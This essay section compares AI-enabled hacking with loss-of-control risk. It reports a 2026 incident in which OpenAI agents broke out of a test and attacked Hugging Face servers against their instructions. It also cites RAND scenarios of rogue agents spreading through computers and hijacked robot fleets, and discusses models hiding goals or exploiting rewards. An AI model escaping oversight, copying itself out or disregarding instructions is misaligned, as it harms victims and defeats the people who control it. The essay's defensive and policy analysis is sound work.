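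A system might behave well only until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which investigators can't do with a human suspect, and they can use other AI systems to help.

Some who favor starting with present harms want most protection to be outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or for stealing passwords, so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection. Email filters, secure browsers and well-protected power stations work whether a person or a model is behind the attack. The best argument for starting with present harms is that these defenses would also help against a misaligned AI system, so the money wouldn't be wasted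 if the pessimists turned out to be right.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI locked away the research model and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, much as the paperclip story predicts. But the agents got into Hugging Face's servers by breaking out of a test, without first earning anyone's trust in small jobs. Gradual adoption protects people only if an AI system has to wait for permission, and these agents didn't have to.

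*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI resembles past technologies. It accepts that the policy conclusions may still be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason: if AI is abnormally powerful, it is even more important not to slow down the people building defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite support the claim that hacking is the threat to worry about. They list job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the large-scale harms, and write that the problem is "most commonly" business practices that magnify inequality. They are also fairly optimistic about hacking, because defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In October 2026, many security firms reported a rise in break-ins, which is a reason to doubt that defenders are currently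 ahead, although the rise may not last.

### The case that loss of control is close

Long before these incidents, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists warned in *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress* that people might "irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". *On the origin of Earth’s Universal BioConsciousness* quotes this warning. In their scenario, people lose control first, and then large-scale cybercrime escalates, perhaps ending in human extinction. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes research and doesn't necessarily represent his own view.

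Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most specific case in 2026. In January he called disaster plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By September he was convinced that companies should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

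He argues that the agents in the attack did little damage because their abilities were limited, and that AI abilities are growing quickly. A more capable group with the same disregard for its instructions could therefore cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that later groups could do worse.

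Whether he is right depends largely on whether AI systems will behave as badly when they are more capable. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in how people reward them, which supports his view. OpenAI's early experiments with its commercial safeguards and Anthropic's account of its newer models count against it, but these are the companies' own findings.

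Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a personal estimate, which he states without a calculation. The botnet he describes wouldn't count as loss of control if engineers could remove it fairly easily.

Amodei wants to use the extra time for research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act as agents well enough for anyone to study what goes wrong. Now they can, and he believes even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and a global agreement.

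In November, Amodei objected to treating AI as if it carried a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and hold back their models. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development. He still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

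Amodei's company sells the technology he wants to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might therefore benefit Anthropic. Karpf's objection is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the rules alone, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

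Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, criticises Amodei from the other direction. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough for systems much more capable than people.

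A slowdown also needs government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If that resistance lasts, the practical choice may be to defend against both hacking and loss of control while AI develops at its present speed, or to do neither very well.

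### The case that they are one problem

Amodei's main example of an AI catastrophe is a botnet, which an ordinary criminal might also build from hacked lawnmowers. An AI system that kept running against its owner's wishes would need computers. Unless somebody gave it some, it would have to rent them under a false identity or break into them through the same security flaws that human hackers use.

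Hackers could also start a loss of control. Suppose a criminal gang steals a capable model's weights, removes its safeguards and uses it to run agents that break into banks. To avoid arrest, the gang has the agents copy themselves onto each new victim's computers and work without further instructions. If the police then seize the gang's own machines, the agents might keep running with nobody able to stop them. This could happen without the gang intending it or any model acting against its developer.

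Parts of that story have already happened separately. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. The operators, who were probably working for the Chinese state, kept control of the agents. The paper warns that agents able to sustain themselves could be very hard to detect and counter, and might pursue unpredictable goals. It calls this risk more speculative than people using such agents as tools.

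During an attack, the victims might not know whether they were facing hackers or an AI that was out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND explored this in a role-playing exercise about an AI "robot insurgency". Participants played a committee of senior US security officials advising the president. In the first round, they faced a huge cyberattack that the government couldn't attribute to anyone. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers.

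RAND ran the exercise four times with different participants. The designers wrote the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that such an attack is likely, but the confusion is realistic. For several days, Hugging Face also knew that AI agents had attacked it but didn't know who was behind them. An official who assumed a foreign government was responsible might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

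The two threats still don't overlap completely. A criminal who hacks a factory arm and moves it by half a degree needs no AI, and the owner loses control only of the arm. An AI system could also misuse access that its owner gave it willingly, and then there would be no break-in for a security team to prevent.

#### One update, many robots

RAND has also described an attack on robots that fits both hacking and loss of control. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots might one day be "one software update or hack away" from serving an enemy. They count self-driving cars and drones as robots, as well as humanoids. RAND first published the paper in April 2025, according to The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025), and a September edition followed.

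The attacker exploits a flaw that many robots share and sends them all malicious instructions. The robots carry out the instructions using artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the paper's worst example, drones and driverless vehicles take explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads so that firefighters can't get through. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping.

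Vermeer and colleagues allow that the attacker could be either a hostile state or a rogue AI system. The robots' owners would face much the same attack in both cases, and fixing the shared flaw would prevent both.

Access on this scale is already realistic. The flaw in Shark's vacuums might have let one person send commands to hundreds of thousands of machines. But a vacuum can't carry explosives. The AGI the paper assumes would also matter in an attack, because each robot has to adapt to its own surroundings. Without AGI, an attacker could still send the same order to every robot. Telling 50,000 delivery robots to stop in the road might block a city's traffic, but a single order like that wouldn't be enough to coordinate an attack on a port.

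The paper gives no probability for its scenario and acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. It also says that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risks in most settings. Donors who support work on catastrophic AI risks provided some of the paper's funding, although RAND says donors do not influence its findings. The scenario is best read as a reason to care about how many machines depend on one key, server or program, which matters even if AGI never arrives.

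### Why counting incidents can't settle the priority

A threat that has never happened can still deserve more money than one that happens daily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers cause 10,000 incidents a year and each costs $1 million. The yearly loss is:

10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion.

If a loss of control would cost $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output, the expected yearly loss is $100 trillion multiplied by the probability of losing control in a given year.

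| Invented yearly probability | Expected yearly loss from loss of control | Compared with $10 billion from hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | 100 times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | One hundredth as large |

If the probability is above 1 in 10,000, loss of control is a larger threat than hacking on this measure, even though only hacking has been observed. Below that probability, hacking is the larger threat.

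A decade or two without a disaster can't show whether the yearly probability of one is above or below 1 in 10,000. If it were 1 in 10,000, the chance of 20 years without a disaster would be 0.9999^20, or about 99.8%. If it were 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 90%. It would take about 30,000 years without a disaster, with the technology unchanged throughout, to be 95% confident from the record alone that the probability is below 1 in 10,000.

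The risk with the larger expected loss isn't automatically the best place to spend the next dollar. At the break-even point, where the two expected losses are equal, money does more good on whichever risk it reduces by the larger share. If $1 billion could prevent either a fifth of all hacking or a hundredth of the danger from loss of control, it would save an expected $2 billion a year if spent on hacking and $100 million a year if spent on loss of control.

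#### Where the probability would come from

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two sound ways to estimate a probability. A car insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, and a poker player calculates the odds from the known contents of the deck. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count and nobody has a precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters rely on personal judgement instead, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

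In a widely quoted result from a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If human-level AI were certain to arrive and the 5% were spread evenly over 50 years, the yearly probability would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the break-even point. On the same assumptions, an answer of 0.05% would give about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the break-even point. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but the resulting dollar figures still rest on opinion.

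The other numbers are uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits people lose when a government restricts AI, or even be sure that a restriction makes a catastrophe less likely. Some people also count the loss of every future generation as part of the harm of extinction. That makes the harm so large that almost any probability of extinction outweighs every present harm, so the calculation gives the same answer whatever the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

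These objections are a strong reason not to use the sum to choose a budget, but a weaker reason to ignore loss of control, because a probability that nobody can measure isn't zero. The usual reply, summed up in the title of *Big bang, low bar*, is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The article criticises an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already poses risks.

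Without a limit, that reply would justify attention to any disaster somebody can imagine. A reasonable limit is to require evidence that at least some of the necessary steps can happen, and the Hugging Face break-in provided such evidence.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

People who want to put AI's present harms first often say that warnings about extinction distract from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

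Participants in three groups saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

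In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such effect. The evidence is therefore against a large distraction effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

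*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the study's result when it says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. The immediate harms in the study were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so applying the result to hacking is an assumption.

People can worry about both threats at once, but money and officials' time are limited. A security engineer who spends a day looking for hidden goals in a model can't spend that day fixing a robot's login. A UK House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely but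 couldn't rule them out, partly because there were no early-warning indicators. An experiment on the public can't show whether such fears distract policymakers.

Talking about extinction may not be the best way to win support for preventing it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages described nearby harms, such as losing a job or damage to mental health. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed. Their finding suggests that people who fear loss of control could gain support by also talking about hacked assistants and robots.

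### Defences against one threat or both

Many of the same measures work against a human hacker and an uncontrolled AI system, because both need access to computers. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights, which is also standard advice for preventing theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists both secure infrastructure for testing models and assessing the risk of loss of control as research priorities.

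The table includes measures from earlier incidents as well as proposals from these researchers.

| Defence | Against people who hack | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model weights and limit outgoing traffic | Makes theft slower and easier to notice | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out |
| Fix known flaws and default passwords | Closes the usual ways in | Leaves an uncontrolled agent fewer computers to take over |
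| Give an agent only the access it needs | Limits what a hijacker gains | Limits what the agent can do by itself |
| Monitor agents, with staff ready to stop them | Can reveal a hijacking | Can reveal unauthorised acts |
| Limit a robot's speed and force in separate hardware | Reduces injuries | Reduces injuries |
| Keep strangers' text away from the model that plans | Blocks many injected instructions | Little help if the model causes the problem itself |
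| Arrest and prosecute attackers | Stops some and deters others | Little help once no person is in charge |
| Train models not to cheat or deceive | Little help against a thief who can retrain the weights | Tackles a main cause |
| Test models for hidden goals | Little help, except perhaps in finding backdoors | May give warning before release |
| Slow the growth of AI's abilities | Doesn't fix flaws in products already on sale | Gives researchers more time |

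The first five are the easiest to justify, because a government or company can adopt them without deciding which threat is worse. Narayanan and Kapoor call policies like these "no regret" and add early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Such measures can, however, make agents less useful and slow engineers down.

Shared defences also might not be enough against a much more capable AI system. Fixing nine out of ten flaws would stop many criminals, who could move on to an easier victim, but an AI system that could search every connected computer for the remaining flaw might still find many machines to run on. This is the strongest reason to also fund research on training and testing models, even if better security comes first.

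Some defences against one threat make the other worse. Letting only a few closely watched companies build powerful AI makes sense if it could escape human control. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that thousands of products would then depend on the same few models, and one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer many competing models, including open ones that defenders can use freely. They admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

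Robot designers face a similar conflict over updates. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept new software only while plugged into an authorised charging station, which would stop a stranger from sending malware by radio. This restriction wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over the maker's update server, because the station would deliver the malicious update. It could also delay an urgent fix for a robot that was away from its station.

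They also propose a wireless signal that makes a malfunctioning or hijacked robot move somewhere safe and shut down. The police could use it to stop a whole fleet, whoever or whatever was controlling it. But a hacker who learned to send the signal could stop the fleet too, much as an intruder on the Vision 60's Wi-Fi could trigger its emergency stop.
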